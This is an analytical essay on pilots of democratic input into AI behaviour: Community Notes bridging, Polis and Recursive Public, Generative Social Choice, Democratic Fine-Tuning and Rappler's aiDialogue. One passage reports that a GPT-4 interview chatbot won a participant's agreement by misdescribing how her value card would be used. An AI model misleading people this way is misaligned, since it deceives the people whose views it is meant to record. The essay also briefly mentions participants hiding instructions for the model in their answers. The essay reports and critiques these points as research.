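For Community Notes, there is good evidence that the hidden scores pick up a real political divide and that raters' approval carries over to people who have never rated a note. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users who weren't in the programme. People who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", reduced agreement by 22%. Compared with baseline methods, the algorithm's notes also scored about ten percentage points higher on helpfulness among Republicans and about three points higher among Democrats.

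*AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (Tang, 2025) recommends Community Notes as a model for letting citizens, instead of companies, decide what "aligned" means. A note corrects a factual claim and readers can check its source, but a guideline such as "AI should stay neutral on abortion" (an invented example) has no source to check, and people may understand it and still reject it. The equivalent test for Aligned would be to show its 30 guidelines to a new sample of people and see whether those with different views accept them.

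Energize AI left out the filters that Community Notes uses to drop raters, so Aligned's code keeps everyone. Community Notes runs its calculation twice, and before the second run it drops raters whose judgments too often differed from the first result, along with people who wrote poorly rated notes. These filters remove about half of the raters. They may keep out careless or malicious users, but in a vote on rules for AI they would exclude people for disagreeing.

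### Recursive Public: whoever the organisers could reach

vTaiwan, Chatham House and a research group called the AI Objectives Institute ran Recursive Public without a panel or any budget for recruitment. vTaiwan is a volunteer community that has brought citizens into Taiwanese lawmaking for a decade. It aims for "voices in the room", which means that everyone with a stake should be present, in whatever proportions. When it discussed how to regulate Uber, for example, it made sure to include Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers.

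Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, describe three groups of participants.

| Group | People | Route | Statements | With at least 70% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | 528 | Website, social media, emails and newsletters | 389 | 307 |
| Youth | 327 | Chatham House's global youth network | 51 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 212 | vTaiwan's networks, social media and direct contact | 75 | 43 |

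The groups add up to 1,067, but elsewhere the report gives the number of online participants as "700+". The lower figure may leave out the youth group, since the international and Taiwanese groups add up to 740. The report also gives the number of youth statements as both 51 and 59.

The international invitation went out in newsletters including those of Effective Altruism London, the Democracy Network and the Aspen Institute's Rising Leaders programme. Of the people who took part, 52% worked in or around AI, 21% worked in academia or education, and about 65% were men. They lived in 52 countries, but 52% were in the United Kingdom, which leaves an average of about five people for each of the others. The team did not try machine translation and listed multilingual discussions as future work, so someone in Senegal who spoke only Wolof had little chance of joining.

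More than a thousand people took part without pay, which is a good response for a pilot. Devine and colleagues take this turnout as a sign that a significant part of the general public wants to help govern AI. But nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, and most of those who accepted the international invitation already worked with AI. A later vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation attracted fewer people. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports 104 online voters by 17 December 2024 and 44 "self-invited" participants at a workshop in Taipei three days later.

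### How Polis finds groups

Recursive Public ran on Polis, where participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. The organisers write the first statements and can reject those that participants add.

Polis arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. With 389 statements, each person is a point in a space with 389 dimensions, which is too many to draw. Polis therefore uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, and plots everyone on a flat map using the top two directions. People who vote alike end up close together on the map.

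Next, Polis divides the people on the map into groups using *k*-means. The software places centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members and repeats until little changes. It first forms up to 100 small clusters, then combines them into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates people most cleanly. The vTaiwan consultation of December 2024 ended with five groups, averaging about 21 voters each.

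Finally, Polis measures "group-informed consensus". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. Polis calculates it by multiplying the groups' estimated approval rates. If it sorted the 100 people in the earlier example into their two camps, statement A would score 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 and statement B 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72. B wins clearly, as it did under Aligned's formula. Unlike the lowest-support measure that Collective Dialogues used, the product takes every group into account, but very low approval in a single group can still give a statement a low score.

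The main difference from Community Notes is that Polis puts each person in one group. Someone halfway between two groups has to go into one of them, and *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that some people may end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views. Wojcik and colleagues see an advantage in their own method because it places people along a continuous line and doesn't need to divide them into groups.

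Polis also has to report between two and five groups, even if opinion has no clear divisions or splits into seven groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each and found that several features of the software, including this limit, shape the result. Each round of grouping also starts from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events, and nobody can reproduce them from the votes alone. Organisers, journalists and researchers nonetheless tend to present the number of groups as a finding about the public. Gelauff advises organisers to clean the data and run their own analysis once voting has closed.

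Recursive Public's international discussion was about an open question, what should top the agenda for AI, and Polis found no very distinct opinion groups. When groups are indistinct, agreement across them means little more than agreement overall. The team therefore added Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute that uses language models to group statements by meaning instead of grouping people by their votes. It sorted 250 statements that were widely agreed with or widely rejected into nine themes, such as digital rights and geopolitics, and an analyst interpreted them.

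### Easy agreement on the agenda, less on the rules

In the international discussion, 79% of the statements had at least 70% agreement and 44% had at least 90%. One of the most popular was that people need education about the benefits and limits of generative AI, with 77 in favour and 3 against. Few people have a reason to object to that, and they could support it without having to choose it over other agenda items. According to OpenAI's transcript of Demo Day, statements about pursuing superintelligence and about focusing on existential risk were much more divisive. Only 46 to 87 people in the group of 528 took a side on each of the six statements that the report highlights as consensual.

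The youth group discussed a harder question, whether AI should change its answers on subjects such as LGBTQ and women's rights to fit local law and culture. Only 2 of its 51 statements reached 70% agreement. Devine and colleagues conclude that consensus may break down when people move from broad priorities to narrow decisions. That is plausible, and it matches what happened to Collective Dialogues' more specific clauses, but here the participants changed as well as the question. The Taiwanese group discussed the same subject, and 57% of its statements reached 70% agreement.

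The count of two also makes the young people look more divided than they were, because it seems to include only statements they supported. They voted 207 to 55 against ChatGPT giving different answers on women's rights in different countries, and 195 to 74 against it obeying a country's laws even where the country does not respect human rights. Yet they agreed, by 144 to 106, that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those traditions. Most of those who took a side accepted adaptation to tradition but opposed it when the statement mentioned rights. The analysts' conclusion that the group was split about evenly between universal principles and local adaptation hides this pattern.

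### A meeting in Taiwan and a plan for London

Only the Taiwanese group later met in person. About 40 people came. The organisers had deliberately sought variety, and at Demo Day they mentioned indigenous people, new immigrants and officials from the agencies that govern AI. Online, the group had disagreed sharply over statements about bias, including one about a comedian who uses ChatGPT to write jokes about LGBTQ people.

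Participants at the meeting partly agreed on three subjects. Most thought that AI companies should not decide whether an output is biased, but they argued over who should. They wanted new rules on data and privacy but disagreed about the limits on using data. They also disagreed about whether a model should adapt its answers to Taiwan, though most liked the idea of letting users switch between versions. That proposal avoids having to choose one version for everyone, and it is more useful than a percentage because it gives a developer something to build. After the meeting, 36 more people added their opinions online.

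vTaiwan and Chatham House proposed to run the pilot in the months before the global AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023, and to present the findings to leaders there. But the London side of the project remained a set of online discussions. Devine and colleagues acknowledge departing from vTaiwan's usual process, which has more face-to-face stages and ends with a decision by Taiwan's parliament. The pilot's results went to OpenAI and back to the participants.

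### How much of the process to give to AI

Recursive Public held roundtables as well as votes. OpenAI reports that participants in both Recursive Public and Deliberation at Scale could see AI improving democratic processes, but were wary of how much power democratic institutions should hand to AI systems and the companies that develop them. Participants in the international discussion wanted a permanent global forum on AI but rejected a world authority over it. Several popular statements there were also warnings that AI would concentrate power in companies or the state.

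The team had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, summarise the youth votes under three themes, with the number of agreements and disagreements for each. The highest number of disagreements for any theme is 104, but one statement on the same page, about women's rights, had 207, so the figures cannot be totals of the votes. Devine and colleagues found that Claude's summary aligned strongly with the human ones. That may be true of the general picture, but anyone who relied on the numbers would have been misled. The team expects officials to keep preferring summaries written by people for now, mainly because officials trust those more.

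### Groups that never joined

A paid panel lets a team recruit many people and fill quotas, but its members have little stake in the subject. They are therefore less likely to try to steer the result, but also less likely to know much about the subject. Recursive Public's volunteers cared enough to take part unpaid, and they wrote hundreds of statements. The organisers could also invite particular people whom a panel might not have included, as they did in Taiwan. However, they could not claim that their participants represented a population, and they said so. An open invitation is therefore a good way to find out which issues and arguments exist, but it does not reliably measure how many people share them.

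Scores for agreement across viewpoints give small groups more influence than a plain count does, which can make up for an unbalanced sample, but only for groups that take part. Suppose the smaller camp of 20 in the earlier example never hears of the vote. The remaining 80 people all approve of statement A, and 85% approve of B. If the general average stays at 0.4, Aligned's formula gives A an own term of 0.6 and B 0.45. Both pass, and A now comes first, although only 30% of the missing camp would have accepted it.

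Polis would make the same error, and it would be harder to notice. Polis must report at least two groups, so it would divide the 80 people along some lesser disagreement. Statement A would have 100% approval in both groups and a perfect consensus score, so it would appear to unite groups that differ. Nothing on the map would show that anyone was missing.

Recruiting more participants by the same route would not help. The largest conversation in Gelauff's data had 33,547 participants and over two million votes. Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement, ran it in 2018 to ask its early supporters what the movement should stand for. Any statement that united the groups Polis found there had the support of different kinds of Aufstehen supporters. That was what the movement needed to know, but it did not show agreement between left and right.

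The missing groups in the two pilots are less obvious. Recursive Public's international discussion had few people from any one country other than Britain, so a group of, say, Nigerian Christians or Indonesian Muslims could hardly have formed, even though the question of local values concerned them directly. If Aligned's Prolific members resembled those in Collective Dialogues, where people worried about AI were only half as common as among American adults, the ratings from worried people might have been too few to shape the viewpoint score.

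Choosing a list of named groups involves arbitrary decisions, but the list can help show who is missing from a sample. Collective Dialogues found that it had too few Hispanic participants when it compared its sample with the census. Groups that software derives from the votes include only people who voted, so they can't show who is missing. The Aligned and Recursive Public teams could have checked for this by comparing their participants with an outside population. Aligned's code could fetch demographic data from Prolific, and Recursive Public asked its international participants about their country, gender, age and work.

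## Generative Social Choice and Democratic Fine-Tuning: alternatives to picking one winner

Aligned and Recursive Public both searched for statements that people with different viewpoints could all accept. That approach discards a view that a fifth of the public holds firmly and everyone else rejects. Generative Social Choice, from a Harvard team, kept such views by publishing several statements in proportion to their support. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which ran Democratic Fine-Tuning, looked for the values behind people's opinions and asked which values were wiser in a given situation.

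Both teams recruited quota samples of Americans through Prolific. Generative Social Choice had 100 participants who gave their opinions and another 100 who judged the result, with quotas for age, sex and race. It aimed to pay $10 to $15 an hour and offered the first group $2 extra for thoughtful answers. Its 200 participants were well short of the 500 OpenAI had asked for. Democratic Fine-Tuning had 500, with quotas for age, sex and party.

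### Five statements for 100 people

Suppose 60 of 100 people want users to control how far a chatbot adapts to them, 20 want it not to adapt at all, and 20 want it to adapt as much as possible. An organiser who picks the five statements with the most supporters may pick five versions of the first view, because each version has 60 supporters. Under proportional representation, each of the five statements represents 20 of the 100 people, so the largest group gets three statements and the other two groups get one each.

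Parliaments share out seats on the same principle, but voters in an election choose from a list of candidates. Nobody has a list of every possible statement about chatbots, and no participant could rate them all. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore used GPT-4 to write new statements and to predict how each participant would rate them.

The predictions relied on a long survey. Participants considered three cases, including whether a chatbot should bring up a possible pregnancy when a woman asks which wine goes with fish after mentioning nausea and fatigue in earlier conversations. They then wrote the rules they would set for all chatbot companies, with arguments for and against. Finally, they rated how well six example statements captured their full opinion, from "not at all" (0) to "perfectly" (4), and explained each rating.

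To predict a participant's rating of a new statement, the software gave GPT-4 everything the participant had written, followed by the statement, and recorded the probability GPT-4 assigned to each rating. If GPT-4 assigned 50% each to "mostly" (3) and "perfectly" (4), the predicted rating was 3.5.

The team tested this by hiding one of a participant's six ratings and predicting it from the rest, 600 times. The predictions were typically within one step of the true rating, though they leaned towards the middle of the scale. Because the method only compares ratings with one another, this would do harm only if it affected people unequally, for example if GPT-4 underrated one group's enthusiasm more than another's. Partly for this reason, the team used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained on human feedback. Earlier research had found that such training can tilt a model towards the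 opinions of certain demographic groups.

### How the software fills the list

With 100 people and five statements, the process has five rounds.

1. GPT-4 writes candidate statements for groups of participants. For each candidate, the software ranks the remaining participants by predicted rating and looks at the 20th-highest. It picks the candidate for which this number is largest.
2. It assigns that statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and sets them aside.
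3. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

Statements are judged by their 20th-highest rating, so a statement has to please 20 people, even if the other 80 hate it. In the last round, only 20 people remain, so the 20th-highest rating is the lowest. These people may have little in common except that earlier statements suited others better, and the final statement may then be a weak compromise.

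Ratings also record how strongly people agree, as the tokens in Inclusive.AI's quadratic voting were meant to do. But participants can rate every statement "perfectly", so they don't have to set priorities.

### The guarantee

Fish and colleagues call their standard balanced justified representation. A list of *k* statements for *n* people meets it if the people can be divided equally among the statements, *n*/*k* to each, so that no group has a valid complaint. A group of at least *n*/*k* people has a valid complaint if they would all rate the same statement, written or unwritten, at or above a certain level, but would all rate their assigned statements below that level.

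In the pilot, *n*/*k* was 20. To see why the process meets the standard, take any 20 people who would all rate some statement "perfectly", and consider the first round in which the software sets one of them aside. All 20 were available until then, so a statement with a 20th-highest rating of "perfectly" was possible. The statement chosen in that round must have done at least as well, so everyone assigned to it, including the member of this group, rated it "perfectly". The 20 people therefore cannot all have been assigned statements they rated lower.

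This standard is weaker than it may sound, because one satisfied member is enough to defeat the group's complaint, even if the other 19 dislike their statements. A group of only 19 people has no claim at all, even if they agree on everything. Fish and colleagues considered a stricter standard, under which no 20 people could all prefer the same other statement to their own, but proved that sometimes no list meets it.

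Requiring each statement to represent an equal number of people prevents a small group from taking up most of the list. Suppose three people get three statements. Two of them like only A1 and A2, and the third likes only B1 and B2. With the list A1, B1 and B2, everyone likes at least one statement, but two of the three statements appeal only to one person. If each statement has to represent one person, one of the first two people is assigned a B statement and can object.

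Balanced justified representation also favours statements that fit people closely. Two people might each have a personal statement that they would rate 3 and the other would rate 0, and there might also be two compromises that both would rate 2. Balanced justified representation requires the two personal statements. Some older standards add up each person's ratings for the whole list, so they favour the two compromises, which total 4 for each person instead of 3. The bridging methods in the other pilots would also favour the compromises.

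### What the guarantee assumes about GPT-4

The proof assumes that GPT-4 predicts every rating correctly and, when asked to write for a group, finds the best of all possible statements. No model does either, so the guarantee holds only for an ideal version of the process. The team could test the predictions against real ratings, but it could not tell how far GPT-4's statements fell short of the best possible ones.

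Another problem is that a model can handle only so much text at once. Suppose one statement would please all 100 participants, but for every set of 16 people there is also a statement that pleases only them. If GPT-4 sees the answers of no more than 16 people at a time, it may return one of these narrow statements every time, since it pleases everyone whose answers the model sees. Five such statements would satisfy at most 80 people, leaving at least 20 without a statement they like, even though one statement would have pleased everyone.

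Real opinions are probably more orderly than that. Fish and colleagues measure this order with the VC dimension, a concept from machine learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest group of people in which, for every possible subgroup, some statement appeals to everyone in the subgroup and no one else in the group. If this number is finite, the software can give GPT-4 the answers of only a random sample of participants in each round and still meet the standard with high probability. The sample has to grow steeply with the number of statements on the list but not with the number of participants, so in principle the method could work for a whole country.

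### Results on personalization and on abortion

Four of the pilot's five statements concern privacy or control. They call for letting users decide whether a chatbot remembers their data, putting privacy and security first, requiring consent for data collection, and letting users control how much chatbots personalize. The remaining statement says that chatbots must avoid false or misleading information. The statements about security and consent are nearly identical. In a proportional list, repetition shows that a view has enough supporters for two statements.

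The second group of 100 then rated the list. Of these, 75% said a statement captured their full opinion "perfectly", and another 18% said one did so "mostly". These figures are high, but few people object to privacy or truthfulness, and the group had no other list for comparison. None of the five statements addresses whether the chatbot should mention a possible pregnancy to the woman asking about wine.

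In August 2024, the team ran a harder test on abortion, using two new groups of 100 people from Prolific, with quotas for gender and 2020 presidential vote. It recruited 110 people per group so it could drop answers that looked careless or written by AI. The resulting list had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one from people who are uncomfortable with abortion but want it legal in cases of special hardship. That roughly matches a Pew poll in which 63% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

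This time, the team also asked GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, to write five statements directly from all 100 participants' answers. The second group rated both lists from 0 to 6. For each list, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| | Team's process | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who gave one of the top two ratings | 84 | 78 |
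| People who gave one of the bottom three ratings | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a complaint | 5 | 9 |

The last row shows how many people would have given a statement from the other list at least a certain rating but rated their own lower than that. A complaint needs 20 people, so neither list failed. The five who could complain about the team's list gave the top rating to a statement that would criminalise abortion in all cases.

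The team's process did best on every measure, but by small margins. Most of the benefit seems to come from having five statements and a capable model to write them. The more elaborate process may matter more when someone tries to cheat or when the model is biased, but the study tested neither. Fish and colleagues say the process needs protection against participants who hide instructions to the model in their answers, and researchers must study the model's biases against groups and viewpoints. For important decisions, they propose a final check in which people vote on the AI's list alongside statements that participants wrote. The organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement gave 20 people a valid complaint.

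*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) develops the original paper's theory further and presents a new implementation, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine).

### An interview instead of a ballot

A company that receives three statements for abortion rights and one against still has to decide how its chatbot should answer a pregnant teenager. Democratic Fine-Tuning tried to produce something a developer could train a model on. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue against targeting either the most popular values or those with bridging support. They say that because people live in different circumstances and learn over time, an average would mean settling for "the fat middle of wisdom". Lowe did most of his work on the paper while a researcher at OpenAI, which funded the project.

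Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent has a ten-year-old who plays on his computer instead of doing homework. The third is about which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used at the US Capitol. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

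Many people begin with a rule or a slogan, such as "abortion is murder". The chatbot was meant to look for the value behind it by asking about a time when the participant had acted on the belief, or about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things people pay attention to when they choose and care about for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy is part of a value, because the opening hours are only a practical concern.

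GPT-4 turned the conversation into a value card with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to look for. For example, the card "Igniting Curiosity" lists signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide users towards their passions. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97% of participants ended up with a card. The software merged cards that expressed the same value, which left 85 cards. Most participants (95%) felt the merged version represented them well.

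A published transcript shows what can go wrong. One participant wrote that abortion is murder, then recalled that when she thought she was pregnant in college, she would have had an abortion. The chatbot proposed a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people to follow other religions. The chatbot assured her that the card was about her own values and would not guide conversations with all users. She accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". But the institute aimed for a single model for people of every ideology and culture. She had agreed to the card based on a misleading description, and the card did not include her condition.

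### Which value is wiser?

Participants then compared other people's values in pairs. The team defined one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else that matters.

Few people could apply this definition unaided, so GPT-4 wrote a short story for each comparison. In one, somebody who wanted to instil discipline in a child realises that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a more effective way to reach it. Participants read three such stories and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person had become wiser.

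The team calls the results a moral graph. Each value is a point, and an arrow runs from one value to another if most voters agreed that the second is wiser in a particular context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The graph from the trial had 100 arrows. At three votes each, 500 people cast at most 1,500 votes, so on average no more than 15 voters backed each arrow.

The team found the leading value in each context using PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself ranks highly. Suppose ten people judge A wiser than B, and ten others judge D wiser than A. A and D get ten votes each, but PageRank puts D first because D also benefits from A's win over B. This assumes that both groups judge wisdom by the same standard, although none of them compared D with B.

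The method still picks winners, but a different value can win in each context. A model could use one value when a user asks for advice and another when the same user begins to panic.

### Did the stories decide the votes?

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway voters. Their prompt told GPT-4 to present each change of values as a plausible gain in wisdom, so "yes" was the natural answer. A good test would be to give half the participants the reverse story, in which a parent who relied on curiosity learns the worth of discipline. If most of them also said "yes", the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than the public's judgment.

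The team has some evidence that its method brings out the judgment of people with relevant experience. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, participants said that they had had one or considered it. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as the team added more votes, but slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. The team sees this as expertise emerging without anyone choosing the experts in advance. However, the evidence covers only one value on one question, and that value came up in only 22% of the 60 conversations. The rest produced 19 other values, so these participants did not reach the same answer despite their shared experience.

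Participants also judged which values would be wise for the question they had picked. Of the cards they saw, they chose 38.2% of those from people who had answered the same question and 38.3% of those from people who had answered a different one. The authors conclude that the values apply to new situations, but many cards may also be general enough to suit almost any question. The software had also selected cards similar to the participant's own value, which made a difference between the two rates less likely.

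### How Republicans and Democrats judged it

Most participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented, 71% said it clarified their thinking, and 75% gained respect for other participants.

In the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report, *OpenAI x DFT*, Republicans endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for even more strongly than Democrats did, and more of them found the process clarifying. Democrats gained more respect for other participants than Republicans did. Both parties trusted the process to produce a wise version of ChatGPT, Republicans especially. According to the report's summary, people gained respect for "those across the political divide", but the survey question was about other participants in general.

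According to the paper's abstract, 89% of participants thought the final moral graph was fair. Each of them saw only three of the 85 values: their own, one that others had voted wiser, and one that others had voted less wise. They then said whether their own value was in a fair position. This is still a good result, since people often resent losing a vote.

For comparison, the team ran two discussions on Polis with 300 Americans each. One repeated Anthropic's experiment using Polis to collect public principles for Claude, and the other used the question about abortion. Democratic Fine-Tuning scored higher on every question about legitimacy. Part of its lead may come from having a chatbot ask people about their lives, which would make them feel heard however their answers were used.

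The design also partly explains the agreement between parties. The chatbot steered people away from positions on abortion and towards reasons others could share, and the team left out any arrow whose direction voters disputed. In the 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute says it dropped only 2 of the 71 arrows that had enough votes. So there was little open conflict, but participants had only answered whether fictional people became wiser. A Republican and a Democrat can both want ChatGPT to help the girl think through her confusion and still disagree about whether it should tell her where to find a clinic.

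Nobody in the trial had used a model trained on the graph, and the institute expects satisfaction to fall once such a model does things that some people dislike. Klingefjord and colleagues add that some questions are power struggles in which one side has to lose. For those, they suggest separate personalised models or another method, such as voting. The institute later raised $5,550 for the next step. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes that step as generating artificial training data for an open-source model.

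### Fair shares within the sample

Both papers call their samples representative, and both methods were designed to be fair to everyone in them. But the software doesn't predict ratings for people outside the samples, and the cards don't include their values.

Suppose 25% of American adults want chatbots never to remember anything about them, but only 10% of Prolific's members do, because people who feel that way tend to avoid online panels. A representative sample of 100 adults would include 25 of these people, enough to guarantee them a statement, but a sample of 100 Prolific members would include only ten, so the software could omit their view without breaking its guarantee.

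A second sample from the same panel would not reveal the error, because it too would contain about ten people with this view. If everyone else was satisfied, the team would report that the list represents 90% of Americans, when the true figure is 75%. Generative Social Choice validated its lists this way, so the 93% in the personalization study shows that the list suited other Prolific members with a similar mix of age, sex and race. Whether it suited other Americans depends on how much the panel resembles them.

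Fish and colleagues say that each statement in the abortion study should ideally represent 20% of the US population, but they also report that their samples had no quota for age and included too many people aged 25 to 44. Their result about random samples does not solve this problem, because it applies only when the software draws its sample from the whole population the list is supposed to represent.

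PageRank can rank a value highly even if few people hold it, so Democratic Fine-Tuning depends less on the size of each group. But at least one person has to express the value, and others have to recognise it as wise. "Informed Autonomy" could rise in the ranking because dozens of participants happened to have faced a decision about abortion. If the question had been about caring for a parent with dementia, few participants might have had that experience, and the graph would have contained little of what such carers know.

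Klingefjord and colleagues say they did not ask whether people felt an appropriate group had been consulted. They limited the trial to Americans because of cost, and write that it is not yet known how well the process works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. In its 2023 report, the institute estimated that a worldwide trial with 100 questions would cost $50,000 for participants and computing, half of what OpenAI had given each team.

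## Rappler and Ubuntu-AI: recruiting in the Philippines and in Africa

Generative Social Choice and Democratic Fine-Tuning recruited through Prolific, which has plenty of American members, but recruitment companies like it are less useful in many poorer countries. OpenAI says most teams struggled to recruit across the digital divide because platforms were unavailable or lacked reach. Rappler and Ubuntu-AI instead found people through public events, a university and local arts organisations. Rappler asked Filipinos what rules AI should follow. Ubuntu-AI paid African artists for pictures and knowledge that could help train AI, and held no vote on rules.

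### A chat room and a conversation

Rappler is a news organisation in Manila whose chief executive, Maria Ressa, shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Its project grew out of its experience with social media. Rappler argues that technology companies failed to invest in staff who understood local concerns, which allowed disinformation and state-sponsored hate to spread. It wanted the Global South's experience to shape the rules for AI.

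The team built a chat room called aiDialogue and prompted ChatGPT to act as Rai, the moderator of a focus group. Participants typed their answers to questions about how AI should behave. Rai summed up the discussion, asked follow-up questions and then suggested policy ideas.

Rappler also held focus groups with a human moderator. The team transcribed these discussions with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, so that a language model could summarise them too. Rappler offered both online and in-person formats so that people could choose the one they found comfortable and those with little access to technology could still take part. Its *Preliminary Report* also lists online surveys as part of the process.

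The groups were small and private, and their members had similar demographic backgrounds. Rappler reasoned that having few participants would make it easier to trace each policy idea back to what somebody had said. Private groups are also harder for an organised campaign to flood, which matters in the Philippines, where networks of fake accounts have manipulated public debate. But a group of students doesn't hear from fishermen or call-centre workers, so its members may never face the strongest objections to their ideas.

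### Who came

The team recruited mainly at events and among its own readers.

| Date in 2023 | Occasion | People it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Social Good Summit, Metro Manila | Leaders in technology, government, business and civil society |
| 6 October | Event at the University of the Philippines Visayas, Iloilo City | About 300 students, media workers, officials and academics |
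| 17 October | Two online sessions | Readers who signed up |

At Rappler's regular summit, Ressa launched the chat room and invited the audience to join. In the same speech, according to Rappler (2023), she warned that people manipulated by technology would "elect illiberal leaders democratically". Audience members who logged on straight afterwards had just heard a forceful case for regulating AI.

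The visit to Iloilo, a city in the central Philippines, was part of a roadshow about online disinformation. Rappler's figure of 300 counts people who attended the event, some of whom may not have joined a focus group. Speakers raised concerns that a panel of Americans might have missed. Ted Aldwin Ong, of a local media council, said that many Western guidelines were of little use to journalists in the area. A government lawyer described social media posts that exposed the identities of abused children.

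In *Artificial intelligence takes PHL by storm*, the journalist Angelo (2023) says he took part in one of Rai's focus groups. He adds that participants were anonymous, and that people who could not attend an event could ask to join by email. For the October sessions, Rappler (2023) asked readers to spend an hour and a half in the chat room, starting at 5 pm or 9 pm. The invitation did not mention payment.

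By 19 October, the day before OpenAI's deadline, Rappler had held 15 sessions on aiDialogue, four of which combined AI and human moderation. Its articles on the results give the number of sessions but not the number of participants. If each session had ten participants, the total would be 150, far below OpenAI's minimum of 500, although the surveys may have added more people.

Rappler later wrote that the consultations ran until November and drew people from all over the country and from various sectors. These people may still have had a lot in common: a student in Iloilo and a civil servant in Manila live hundreds of kilometres apart, but both are probably well educated, online and interested in public affairs. Meeting in person can include people without internet access only if the organisers go where such people already gather, such as a market or a village hall rather than a university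 campus.

### People preferred a human moderator

Participants recognised that an AI moderator could serve many more people. But more of them found the human-led discussions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy, and these discussions made them feel heard.

The four combined sessions are useful here because they presumably let the same people try both formats. But people typed to Rai and spoke to the human moderator, so they may have preferred talking to typing. A group that spoke to an AI, or typed to a human, would help separate the effect of the moderator from the effect of speaking or typing.

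Rappler also wanted to know whether people express their views differently in writing and in speech. Its articles report which format people preferred, but not whether the face-to-face groups wanted different rules from the online groups. The team could have tested this by asking each group the same question in both formats, with half the groups typing first and half speaking first.

The 15 sessions produced 95 policy ideas, or about six per session. Rappler calls them initial ideas, and neither of its articles on the results reports a vote on them. The team found that language models were poor at writing enforceable rules and concluded that human experts had to help. For example, transparency was one of the participants' main concerns, but a rule requiring it has to specify what a company must publish, by when, and who will check.

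In DW Akademie's interview *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*, Don Kevin Hapal, Rappler's head of data and innovation, says that local governments later used aiDialogue to consult residents and then drew up local policies, and that Rappler earned money by using AI for market research. Rappler also had many conversations with OpenAI, but he says nothing concrete came of them. The local governments had an advantage over the pilot because they could act on the answers to their own questions.

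### How one missing word can reverse a policy

In the chat room, ChatGPT worked from text that participants had typed, but in the spoken groups Whisper first had to transcribe recordings. Rappler found that some of its errors in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon significantly altered the meaning of what people said. Tagalog is the basis of the national language, Filipino. Binisaya, also called Cebuano, is widely spoken in the central and southern Philippines, and Hiligaynon is the main language of Iloilo.

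Rappler's articles don't quote any of the faulty transcripts, but an invented example shows how the damage can spread. A teacher says in Tagalog, "Hindi dapat palitan ng AI ang mga guro", which means that AI should not replace teachers. Whisper misses the first word, "hindi", which means "not". The process then continues as follows:

1. The transcript states that AI should replace teachers.
2. A language model summarises the discussion and reports that a participant wants AI to replace teachers.
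3. The model drafts a policy idea that schools should replace teachers with AI where they can.

Seven of the teacher's eight words are correct and the faulty sentence is grammatical, so anyone who reads only the transcript has no reason to doubt it. The summary makes the error even harder to notice because it leaves out the hesitations and odd phrases that might have made a reader suspicious.

A few reversed answers have little effect on the results of a survey of 1,000 people, particularly if as many are reversed in one direction as in the other. In a focus group of eight, even one reversed answer can distort the findings, because one person may be the only source of an idea.

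Rappler kept the groups small so that ideas could be traced back to their source, but tracing would not necessarily catch the mistake either. The transcript contains a sentence that supports the policy about teachers. Only someone who listened to the recording and understood Tagalog would find out that the teacher had said the opposite.

Whisper's errors also affected some participants more than others. They didn't affect people who typed or people whose English Whisper transcribed well. Rappler had added spoken discussions partly for people who were less comfortable with technology, so the errors were most likely to misreport what was said by the people Rappler had made a special effort to include.

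The human moderator could have reduced the risk with little effort by reading the policy ideas back to the group before everyone left. Native speakers could also have checked the 95 ideas against the recordings, much as native speakers checked the final statements in Konya and colleagues' dialogues with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

### Error rates in 2023 and 2026

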